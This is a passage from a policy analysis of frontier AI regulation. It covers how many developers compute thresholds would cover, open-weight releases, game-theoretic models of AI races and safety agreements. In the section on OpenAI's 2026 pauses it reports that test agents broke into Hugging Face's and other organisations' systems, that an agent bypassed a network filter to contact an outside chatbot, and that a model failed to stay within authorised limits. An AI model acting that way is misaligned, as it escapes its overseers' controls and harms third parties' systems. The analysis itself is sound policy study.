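Far fewer organisations would build such a model than could pay for it. Anthropic's comments suggest Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Thousands of companies and governments have that much money, yet Epoch found only 12 developers that had trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Most organisations lack the staff to train a large model, and they have little reason to hire them when they can buy access to a better model than they could build. If only one in ten of the 245 organisations built such a model,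 there would be about 25 developers.

However, regulators can't safely plan only for the organisations that want to build a model today. A government that feared losing access to American models might decide to pay for its own. An intelligence agency or a criminal group may want the abilities that commercial developers refuse to sell, and it won't announce its plans. The number of organisations able to build a model is therefore a useful upper limit on how many must meet the standard, as long as nobody steals or publishes a model.

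### How many models will exceed the legal thresholds?

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models will exceed each compute threshold. The table gives its median forecasts, with 90 per cent prediction intervals in brackets.

| End of year | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
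| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

They assume that the total computing used for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year and that 30 to 40 per cent of it goes into training released models. They divide that share between large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. When they applied the method to 2020 to 2023, every actual count fell within their intervals. This is a fairly weak test, because they had fitted the method to data that included those years.

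The actual counts are a better test of the forecasts, and so far they fit reasonably well. Kumar and Manning put the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP at 23 at the end of 2024 and forecast 45 by the end of 2025. Epoch counted 33 in mid-2025, about halfway between the two. Above 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch had found only two models, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, compared with a forecast of seven by the end of the year.

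Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) similarly forecasts about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of 10 and 80. Both forecasts extrapolate from the same Epoch database, so their agreement should add less confidence than if they used separate data.

There will be far fewer developers than models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33 models on Epoch's list, and they will keep adding more. Kumar and Manning also expected the number of developers carrying out the largest training runs to grow, and gave Inflection and Mistral as examples of newcomers. Both have since fallen behind. But the forecast leaves out companies that modify other developers' models, and some of those might also have legal duties.

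Kumar and Manning also consider a moving threshold, which would cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. It would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, so a regulator's workload would stay about the same. A moving threshold suits dangers that appear first at the frontier, but not a danger that arises at a fixed level of capability, because new models at that level would eventually fall outside the rules without being any safer.

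A fixed compute threshold has a similar weakness. If training methods become three times more efficient each year, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train in 2025 will take only 3.7 × 10²⁴ in 2028, which is below both the Californian and the European thresholds. By then the law could cover 165 models and still not cover a new model as capable as the one it was written for. To keep covering models of the same capability, regulators would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds every year, which would make the number of covered models grow even faster.

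### What if one failure is enough?

Suppose each organisation meets a standard with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The probability that all *n* of them do is 0.95ⁿ.

| Organisations | Probability that all comply | Reliability each needs for a 95% chance that all comply |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.86 | 98.3% |
| 5 | 0.77 | 99.0% |
| 12 | 0.54 | 99.6% |
| 20 | 0.36 | 99.7% |
| 80 | 0.02 | 99.94% |

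A level of reliability that gives good odds with three companies is therefore far too low with 80. Regulators could demand higher reliability from each organisation, but checking whether a company is 99.94 per cent reliable is probably impossible.

Real organisations don't fail independently. They may use the same safety tests, hire the same auditors, or respond to the same price war. Suppose that in nine years out of ten each complies with probability 0.99, and in the tenth, when conditions are bad, with probability 0.59. The average is still 0.95, but the chance that all 20 comply in a given year rises from 0.36 to 0.74. But in a bad year, about eight of the 20 fail at once. Linked failures make the common cause more important relative to the number of organisations. If everyone relies on the same flawed test, for example, fixing the test does more good than reducing the number of developers.

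Average compliance can also be high when one organisation refuses to meet the standard. If 19 out of 20 developers are perfectly reliable and the last ignores the standard, the chance that all 20 comply is zero. A regulator may then gain more by persuading or forcing that developer to comply than by making the other 19 more careful.

A standard doesn't have to bind everyone if the harm grows in proportion to use. For example, if chatbots give dangerous medical advice and the developers that serve 95 per cent of users fix the problem, most of the harm disappears even if the rest do nothing. A duty to warn software makers about newly discovered flaws can also work when only frontier developers comply, provided the software makers fix the flaws before other developers catch up.

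Sometimes a control at another step towards harm can remove the need for every AI developer to meet a standard. Someone who wants to make a virus needs biological materials as well as instructions, so companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers. Safety then depends less on every model's safeguards, although the screening companies have to meet a standard of their own.

### What does an open-weight release change?

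An open-weight release can give thousands more people and organisations a copy of a model without increasing the number of developers. A safety standard that had to bind only the publisher before the release would then have to bind everyone with enough hardware to run the model, and some of them will train the safeguards out of their copies.

The best time to apply a standard is therefore before release, when the number of organisations is still small. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai publish most of the strongest open-weight models, and a few others, such as MiniMax and Xiaomi, are not far behind. If one of them publishes a dangerous model, anyone can obtain it, however careful the others are. If six developers each independently hold back such a model with probability 0.95, there is a 26 per cent chance that at least one releases it.

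These companies have also mostly not adopted voluntary standards. None of the six has signed the EU code. Only MiniMax and Zhipu made the Seoul commitments, and neither had published a safety policy by December 2025. Even if every American developer met a standard, it would therefore do little to limit the threshold count once Chinese open-weight models passed the same level.

Alibaba's Qwen models have more than 150,000 modified versions, too many for any regulator to examine individually. Epoch expects the EU rules to cover a modified version separately only if the changes significantly alter the model's risk. This keeps the count manageable, but somebody must notice which few versions are dangerous.

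### Could governments regulate chip makers and cloud companies instead?

Chip makers and cloud companies can help governments find the developers a safety standard should bind, but the developers must still meet it themselves. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for three months, if each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. A supplier can hardly overlook a customer of that size. Governments could require suppliers to report such customers and to refuse to supply those that don't meet the standard.

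Regulating the suppliers of computing power is attractive because their number stays small while the number of capable developers grows. Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei design most of the chips, and TSMC manufactures nearly all the advanced ones outside China. There are more cloud companies, and Anthropic alone has deals with at least six. In January 2025 the US government adopted rules that combined limits on chip exports with controls on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but a new administration withdrew them four months later.

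Better training methods would gradually weaken this kind of control. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a developer that needs 32,000 chips today will need about 1,200 of the same chips in three years. Many ordinary businesses and universities could rent that number, and a developer could try to hide by splitting the work between several suppliers. Rules that apply only to new American sales would also not cover chips that companies already own or chips made in China.

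Controls on computing do even less to restrict those who only run a model, because a trillion-parameter model can fit on 16 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. No government could monitor every organisation that owns 16 such chips.

Suppliers are also poorly placed to judge safety. They can see how much computing power a customer uses, but not whether its model is dangerous. Several compete with the developers they supply, so they would be deciding whether a rival may train its next model. An independent body would still have to assess each developer.

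### Why do written safety cases suit a small number of developers?

A *safety case* is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear plants, petrochemical installations and railways in some countries need one before they may operate. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) compares this approach with fixed rules, which regulators can check more consistently and which usually cost developers less. But nobody yet knows which rules would make a frontier model safe. A safety case leaves the developer, which knows the most about its model, to work out what would make it safe and convince the regulator.

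*Safety cases for frontier AI* lists a small number of covered developers among the conditions that favour this approach. Compliance costs then fall on few companies, and the regulator can review each case promptly and thoroughly. A rough calculation using Kumar and Manning's median forecasts for 2028, and assuming that one review takes two person-years, shows how much the number of developers matters.

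| Models that need a safety case | New models in 2028 | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| At least a tenth of the largest training run | 15 | 30 |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 34 | 68 |
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | 48 | 96 |

A government could easily afford 96 salaries. It would have more trouble finding 96 people who can judge such an argument, because AI companies want to hire the same people and can pay them much more. If the regulator had only 30 reviewers and had to examine all 48 models, one year's submissions would take more than three years to review, and most of the models would be obsolete before their reviews were finished.

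Safety cases also add proportionally more to the cost of cheaper models. A $5 million safety case would add half a per cent to the cost of a $1 billion model, which a frontier developer would hardly notice, but almost a third to the cost of a $16 million copy. A small developer may then decide not to build the model, or may move to a country with weaker rules.

Regulators could use the two approaches in sequence as a capability spreads. *Safety cases for frontier AI* suggests that they could use what they learn from frontier developers' cases to write rules for models behind the frontier. For example, the first three developers to build a dangerous model would each have to argue that its model is safe, and the next twenty would follow a checklist based on the arguments that had held up. If open-weight models remain six to seven months behind the frontier, a regulator would have roughly that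 long to review the cases and write the checklist.

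## Do more competitors make developers less careful?

More competitors probably make developers less careful, but the first one or two close rivals matter much more than the fourth or fifth. The effect also depends on how much the winner gains and whether careless developers lose customers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies both take rivals' conduct into account. Yet OpenAI paused training and shelved a finished model in 2026, when competition was very close.

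### How does a close rival reduce safety?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

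A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams. If *e* = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so what matters is when the follower would try to overtake it:

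1. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ.
2. By doing so, the follower gets an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ.
3. By staying behind, it gets *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader's AI works with probability *s*.
4. The follower therefore stays behind as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, which means that *s* can be at most Δ/*e*.

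The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is greater than 1. For example, if the teams have capabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, then Δ = 0.2, and with *e* = 0.5 the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The follower could overtake it by choosing a safety level just under 0.2, for an expected payoff just under 0.2. Staying behind gives the follower 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it has no reason to overtake.

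With more teams, the leader's safety still depends only on its lead over the second team. If *n* teams draw their capabilities at random between 0 and μ, those capabilities divide the range into *n* + 1 gaps of the same average size. The expected lead is therefore μ/(*n* + 1), and the expected safety level is μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) if μ is no greater than *e*. The table uses μ = 0.5.

| Teams | Expected safety, *e* = 1 | Expected safety, *e* = 0.5 | Expected safety if nobody knows any team's capability, *e* = 1 |
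|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

Going from two teams to five halves the expected safety level, from 0.17 to 0.08. A team with no rivals would choose complete safety, so most of the loss comes from adding the second team. Halving the enmity between five teams raises expected safety as much as removing three of them.

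The last column shows that teams are safer when they know less. A team cuts its precautions to stay ahead if it knows a rival is close behind, but if it knows nothing, it has to choose a level of precaution that makes sense on average. Public rankings of AI models may therefore increase the pressure on developers, although they are also useful to customers and regulators.

More teams can reduce the danger when winning depends much more on capability than on cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a 3.0 per cent chance of disaster with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others. If the teams know one another's capabilities, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from about 10 to 22 per cent.

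Frontier developers are in between, because they can test their rivals' released models but not unreleased ones. Skipping a month of safety tests could decide which of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google is first, but a developer six months behind can't take the lead that way. The pressure to skip tests therefore depends mainly on how many developers are at the frontier.

### Why would firms race if they expect to lose from it?

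*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Safety reduces the chance of "doom", a catastrophe that harms every firm.

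When more firms compete, each spends a larger share of its budget on speed. In a simple contest where a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total speed, becoming 1 per cent faster improves that chance by about 0.5 per cent against one equal rival and by 0.8 per cent against four. A firm with many rivals therefore gains more from each extra dollar it spends on speed. Total industry spending doesn't have to rise, because the money moves from safety to speed.

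Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical number of firms above which firms keep racing even though building AGI has a negative expected value for the winner. In this invented example, the winner gains 100 if it succeeds, and every firm loses 150 if doom occurs.

| Firms | Chance of doom once somebody builds AGI | Expected payoff of the winner | Expected payoff of each loser |
|---|---|---|---|
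| 2 | 20% | 50 | –30 |
| 4 | 35% | 12.5 | –52.5 |
| 5 | 40% | 0 | –60 |
| 6 | 45% | –12.5 | –67.5 |

The critical number of firms here is five, so with six, all of them would be better off if nobody built AGI. But each would rather win than lose, because a loser suffers just as much from doom and has no chance of the prize. Dziuda gives the same explanation in a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work. This incentive may help explain why the heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions of dollars on it.

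The critical number also determines what happens when every firm gets more resources. AGI arrives sooner either way, but it becomes safer if there are fewer firms than the critical number and more dangerous if there are more. This is probably because firms race for different reasons in the two cases. Below the critical number, success is worth having, and a firm that can move faster has more to lose from a disaster, so it spends some of the extra resources on safety. Above it, firms race mainly because losing would be even worse than winning. Extra resources make their rivals faster, which makes losing more likely and more urgent to avoid, so they spend their own on speed.

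Limiting developers' access to computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with only a few firms. Dziuda suggests that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. But nobody has estimated the critical number for the real industry, so we don't know whether three frontier developers would be above or below it.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a starker conclusion with only two competitors. One of them deploys AGI first, at a cost of *I*. The AGI is safe with probability π, in which case it is worth V, and the loser gets a share S of that value. If it is unsafe, both competitors lose D. Each competitor wants to be first once V exceeds the first of these thresholds, but deployment has a positive expected value only above the second:

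- Deploying beats letting the rival deploy: V > *I* / ((1 − 2S)π)
- Deploying has a positive expected value: V > (*I* + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". The harm from a catastrophe, D, doesn't appear in the first threshold, because a competitor suffers it whether it deploys or its rival does. If *I* = 10, π = 0.8, S = 0 and D = 100, the suicide region runs from 12.5 to 37.5. If D = 1,000, it runs from 12.5 to 262.5. In this model, a worse catastrophe doesn't deter either competitor, but it makes more races irrational for the two as a group.

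A competitor that believes it is safer than its rival is even more eager to deploy. If it thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7, deploying first reduces its expected loss from a catastrophe by 0.1 × 100 = 10. That is enough to offset the whole cost of deployment, so it would deploy even if the AGI were worth nothing to it. Companies that entered the race because they distrusted the others' safety may well reason this way. The same calculation implies that a company should hold back if it thinks its rival is safer, but few seem to think so.

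This argument's main weakness is its assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. If waiting could persuade the rival to wait too, the size of the catastrophe would matter again. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), for example, two firms that are level can pause together under some conditions. Tan cites similar work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon but argues that it describes the time before a race starts.

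### How much difference could a fourth competitor make?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents the only recent model here that quantifies the effect of each extra developer. It covers a "takeoff" period, from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Faster research is more dangerous because safety researchers have less time to learn. A lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's future earnings.

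A lab agrees to a month's delay only if the delay reduces the total danger by at least:

N·*r* + κ(N − 1)π

In this formula, N is the number of labs and *r* is the monthly discount rate, which measures impatience. The strength of the contest, κ, measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and π is now the prize's share of the industry's total value. The first term grows with N because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates, and the second grows because each lab has more rivals to take the prize from.

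| Labs | Reduction in danger a lab requires for a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The percentages in the second column are reductions in cumulative hazard, not percentage points of probability. If the labs instead followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would require only a 0.25 per cent reduction for each month's delay. The takeoff would then last 69 months, with a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe.

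These numbers don't predict real risks. The 75 per cent chance of catastrophe and the 18-month takeoff come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that three labs would spend exactly half their computing power on capability research. If the chance of catastrophe at that speed were 25 per cent, racing would add 21 percentage points rather than 69, compared with the common rule.

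The comparisons between rows are more useful. A third lab adds 22 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, a fourth adds 6, and a fifth adds nothing. The fifth has no effect because labs in the model always spend 5 per cent of their computing power on safety, and with four labs they already spend the other 95 per cent on capability research. No real company could do this, since it would have no computing power left to serve customers. In the model, making the prize depend less on speed can reduce the risk as much as removing a competitor. With three labs and a prize that depends half as strongly on speed, the chance of catastrophe is 49 per cent, slightly lower than with two labs and the original prize.

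The table assumes that an extra lab doesn't directly increase the industry's total danger if everyone works at the same pace. If each lab instead adds its own fixed danger, some labs may slow down when new competitors enter, because each is less likely to win the prize. But Gan finds that the total danger still rises with each added lab as the number grows from one to five.

Requiring more safety work reduces the danger by less than one might expect. If every lab has to use 25 per cent of its computing power for safety instead of 5 per cent, the three labs increase their capability research from 50 to 75 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 per cent, but the same amount of safety work under the common rule would reduce it to about 4 per cent.

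### Can competition also make developers wait too long?

A developer can also gain by letting a rival release its product first and learning from what goes wrong. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can release an AI product now or test it first and release it later. The product is unsafe with probability λ, and a firm that releases an unsafe product incurs a liability L. If one firm releases a safe product early, it keeps a share *k* of the market after the other joins.

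In this example, λ = 0.55 and L equals the profit a firm would earn in one period from a safe product without competition. The two firms' products are either both safe or both unsafe, and testing always reveals which. The early firm keeps 80 per cent of the market. The table shows what one firm can expect to earn over the two periods, counting one period's profit from a safe product as 1.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
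|---|---|---|
| This firm waits | 0.225 | 0.090 |
| This firm releases now | 0.260 | 0.175 |

In this *race to the bottom*, each firm earns more by releasing now, whatever its rival does. But if both release now, they earn 0.175 each, compared with 0.225 each if both wait for the tests.

If the early firm keeps only 60 per cent of the market, each firm does better by waiting. At 65 per cent, a firm wants to wait if its rival waits and release if its rival releases, so the fear that a rival will release first can start a race even though both firms would rather wait. A race is also more likely the more similar the products are. A firm whose own product is safe can then expect a safe competitor later, so it has more to gain from an early start.

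The opposite problem can arise when tests are less reliable. Suppose λ = 0.6, tests find 80 per cent of dangerous faults, and the early firm keeps 60 per cent of the market. If one firm goes first, it can expect to earn 0.04, while the other learns from its experience and can expect to earn 0.16. Each would earn 0.092 if both waited, so neither wants to go first. Yet their combined profit would be 0.20 if one went first, compared with 0.184 if both waited.

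This wait is too long only from the firms' point of view. Choi and colleagues find that when an accident would harm society much more than the firms, society usually does best if both firms wait. They also assume that a company can withdraw an unsafe product after the first accident. OpenAI can switch off a model on its own servers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, so the benefit of learning from an early release is smaller for open-weight models.

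A model with two firms suggests that reducing the advantage of being first could prevent a race even if the number of competitors stays the same. It doesn't show what adding a third firm would do.

### Are the models' assumptions realistic?

Most of these models assume that one firm wins a large prize, that safety work slows development, and that customers don't pay for safety. Each assumption is partly true of frontier AI.

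**A single prize.** Today's market doesn't have a single winner, since Anthropic and OpenAI both have large sales whichever is ahead. In Tan's model, with the same numbers as before, the suicide region disappears if the loser receives 40 per cent of the value, because both thresholds are then 62.5.

A winner-takes-all prize is more plausible if AI can soon speed up its own development. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* links the temptation to cut corners to the possibility that transformative AI gives its first developer a large advantage. Developers may therefore race for a prize they expect in a few years, even though current profits are widely shared. They might race less if they could not keep their discoveries to themselves. Gan calculates that if every lab published its findings immediately, no lab could get ahead and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. But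 publication would also help everyone else build dangerous models.

Safety work can slow developers down, because tests take time and computing power used for safety research isn't available for capability research. However, many precautions also improve the product. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that safety spending is hard to separate from spending on quality, so fierce competition should encourage developers to prevent many kinds of accident. For example, an AI agent that deletes a customer's files is unsafe and hard to sell.

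The argument is weaker for rare disasters. A developer may never experience the disaster its tests were meant to prevent, and customers cannot tell from ordinary use whether the tests were thorough. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that leading companies neglect catastrophic risks, citing a growing number of reports that they have rushed tests for dangerous capabilities.

Businesses pay for security and reliability, which protect them, but they have less reason to pay for protecting strangers. Some customers even prefer weaker safeguards, as Z.ai's staff reportedly did when they gave up on distilling Claude Fable. A stricter developer can therefore lose some sales to a more permissive one, and it loses more if customers have many alternatives.

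### What do the developers' own policies say about rivals?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both said that their safety measures may depend on what their competitors do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for severe risks, lets the company reduce its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must confirm the release, announce the change publicly and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. The company also promises to remain more careful than the other developer.

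The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but it doesn't guarantee much if the other developer is reckless. The more developers there are, the more reckless the worst of them is likely to be. If each developer's level of care were a random number between 0 and 1, the lowest of three would be 0.25 on average, and the lowest of ten would be 0.09. A follower could also trigger the clause by releasing a model that is half a year behind, because the clause applies to any model with dangerous capabilities. So how careful a frontier developer is can depend on how many developers reach the dangerous-capability threshold.

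Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so this clause may change.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to Armstrong and colleagues' prediction that a developer's precautions depend on its lead over whoever is second. Leads among the top three developers rarely last more than a few months, so Anthropic may seldom meet the condition for a pause.

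Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its safety measures could slow the company down. The warning is routine and doesn't show that Anthropic plans to weaken those measures. But now that Anthropic is a public company, its managers will have to explain any expensive delay to many more shareholders.

### Why did OpenAI pause anyway?

OpenAI slowed down several times in 2026, which is hard to explain if developers care only about winning. In July, AI agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then stopped part of its training for two weeks, as it announced on 18 August. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published in September, says that it also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

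The next pause came after an agent got around a network filter during training on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. It then said it would pause other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). A few days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

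OpenAI made these last decisions within days of Anthropic's release of Opus 5.5, when a developer that cared only about its competitive position would have wanted a new model quickly. Anthropic had also slowed some of its own work. In August it said it had paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' cyberattack skills, after its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests.

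The pauses are good evidence that competition doesn't force developers to ignore a danger they have already found. They are weaker evidence about dangers nobody has found yet, because each pause followed an incident or a failed test. In the model by Choi and colleagues, racing makes firms skip or shorten tests, but it doesn't make them release a product that a test has shown to be unsafe. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra fits this pattern, but outsiders usually don't learn about the tests that developers skipped.

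OpenAI also had commercial reasons to stop. An agent that attacks other companies exposes its developer to lawsuits and new regulation, and few businesses would give such an agent access to their systems. The pauses may therefore show that safety and commercial interests sometimes coincide, as Hausman's study of nuclear plants also suggests. In November, OpenAI still limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved customers, although it could have earned more in the short run by selling the model widely.

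The effect of one developer's pause on the danger depends on its rivals. In Gan's calculation, if one of three labs almost stops its capability research, the other two cut the share of their computing power they spend on such research from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That fall is about a quarter of what the same restriction on all three labs would achieve. OpenAI's pauses were much shorter than the one in Gan's calculation, so they probably had little direct effect on the industry's pace.

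### Does competition reduce safety in other industries?

Studies of other industries have conflicting results, partly because customers want different things. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) used records of 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State to compare garages that had many competitors nearby with garages that had few.

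Garages with more local competitors passed considerably more cars. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed. Drivers want a pass even if their car pollutes, and price restrictions made it harder for garages to compete by charging less. Some seem to have competed by being lenient, which was illegal. New garages were especially lenient, apparently to attract their first customers.

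The study is large, but the number of competitors each garage faced wasn't random. Areas with many garages may differ in other ways, such as the kinds of cars people drive, and it is hard to allow for all of them. The finding that strict garages lost customers makes it more convincing that competition leads to leniency, because it shows directly why a garage would want to be lenient.

Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) found no such decline in safety at US nuclear reactors. From the late 1990s, many US states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities with regulated prices sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to companies that had to sell electricity at market prices. Hausman compared how safety changed at the reactors that were sold with how it changed at the others over the same period. This method removes the effect of changes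 that affected all reactors, such as new national safety rules.

The reactors that changed hands did not become less safe, and on some measures they may have become safer. They also produced more electricity. A likely reason is that owners who sell at market prices lose money whenever a reactor shuts down unexpectedly, so they profit from preventing faults. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also continued to inspect every reactor and could order an unsafe one to close.

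This evidence has two limitations. The measures cover fairly frequent events such as unplanned shutdowns, and no US reactor had a catastrophic accident that could show whether the risk of one had changed. Ownership also became more concentrated after the reform, with three companies controlling more than a third of US nuclear capacity (Davis and Wolfram, 2012), so the study is better evidence about the profit motive than about the number of firms.

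Frontier AI resembles emissions testing when customers want a model to help with something harmful, and nuclear power when an accident would interrupt the developer's own business. The same developer can face both kinds of pressure, so it may work hard to stop its agents from damaging customers' systems but spend too little on preventing a customer from attacking somebody else.

Economists have long debated whether competition makes banks less careful. Michael Keeley (1990) argued that American banks took more risks as deregulation increased competition, because lower future profits gave them less to lose if they failed. Deposit insurance also meant that other people would bear much of the cost of a failure.

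Boyd and De Nicoló (2005) pointed out that the opposite could happen. Banks with little competition charge more interest on loans, and businesses may take bigger risks to repay them. With Abu Al Jalal, they later examined 2003 data on about 2,500 US banks and a separate sample of banks in 134 countries. In both samples, banks in more concentrated markets were more likely to fail. But concentrated markets may differ from competitive ones in many other ways.

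Jiang, Levine and Lin (2017), in *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?*, tried to deal with this problem by using the dates on which US states let in banks from other states. A bank's exposure to new competition depended on those dates and on its distance from possible entrants, neither of which it controlled. They found that more competition reduced banks' profits and made them take considerably more risk. This is probably the stronger evidence for US banks, and it supports Keeley.

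Keeley's argument suggests that a profitable frontier developer has a good reason to be careful. Anthropic's shareholders, for example, could lose most of the company's very high market value after a serious accident. More competitors would weaken that reason by reducing the profits a developer has to protect. But a developer's owners, like those of an insured bank, can lose only what they have invested, however much damage an accident does to everyone else.

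## Can competing developers agree on safety standards, and does their number matter?

Two or three developers can probably keep a safety agreement if they can check on one another, but each additional developer makes this harder. The agreements of 2026 open developers to outside scrutiny but do not limit how fast they build AI. A joint slowdown could break competition law, and if it lasted much longer than six months, it would have to include Chinese developers.

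### Why do larger groups find it harder to keep an agreement?

Economists usually use a repeated price-setting game to study agreements between competitors. Suppose *n* equal firms sell the same product and agree on a high price, which earns them a joint profit of 1 each period. A firm that keeps the agreement gets 1/*n* every period. A firm that secretly undercuts the others takes the whole profit once, and then a price war leaves every firm with no profit.

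How a firm compares these options depends on its *discount factor* δ, which is what a dollar in the next period is worth to it today. Keeping the agreement is worth (1/*n*)/(1 − δ) in total, and breaking it is worth 1. The agreement therefore holds only if every firm has:

δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

If the others need *k* periods to notice the breach, the cheating firm takes the whole profit for *k* periods and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*. The table shows how long a breach can stay secret before the agreement stops being worth keeping. Its patient firms value a dollar next month at 99 cents today, and its impatient firms value it at 90 cents.

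| Firms | Discount factor needed if a breach lasts one period | Longest secret breach, patient firms | Longest secret breach, impatient firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 69 months | 6.6 months |
| 3 | 0.67 | 40 months | 3.8 months |
| 5 | 0.80 | 22 months | 2.1 months |
| 10 | 0.90 | 10 months | 1.0 month |

An AI developer could be as impatient as assumed in the last column if it believed there was a 10 per cent chance each month that a rival would win the race permanently. A large training run can take about three months. Three developers this impatient could just about deter one another from doing such a run in secret, but five could not.

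The formula overstates the gain from cheating, because a developer that cheats wouldn't take every customer from its rivals. It also overstates the punishment, since real price wars end.

A safety agreement is harder to monitor than a price agreement, because anyone can look up a price but outsiders can't see whether a developer skipped a test or started training early. A developer also keeps what it gains by cheating, since its rivals can't take back a capability it has already built. If they retaliate by racing, they put everyone in more danger, whereas a price war benefits customers. But a catastrophe would destroy the cheat's own profits too, so a developer has some reason to be careful even if nobody is watching.

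### When would two rivals slow down by choice?

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh build these features into a model of two firms. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed) and can change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1.

A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm's AI is above the level that safety research can handle. It could then come at any moment, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. Pausing development doesn't remove the danger immediately, because the existing AI stays above the safe level until safety research catches up.

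A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at a lower rate β as its rival's does. What the firms do depends on the *effective hazard*, roughly the rate at which disasters would strike in an all-out race:

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), both firms race, and they can't sustain a joint slowdown.
- Between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and "pacing" (advancing only as fast as safety research) are equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its behaviour alone.
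- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and an all-out race is not, provided each firm can see the other's progress.

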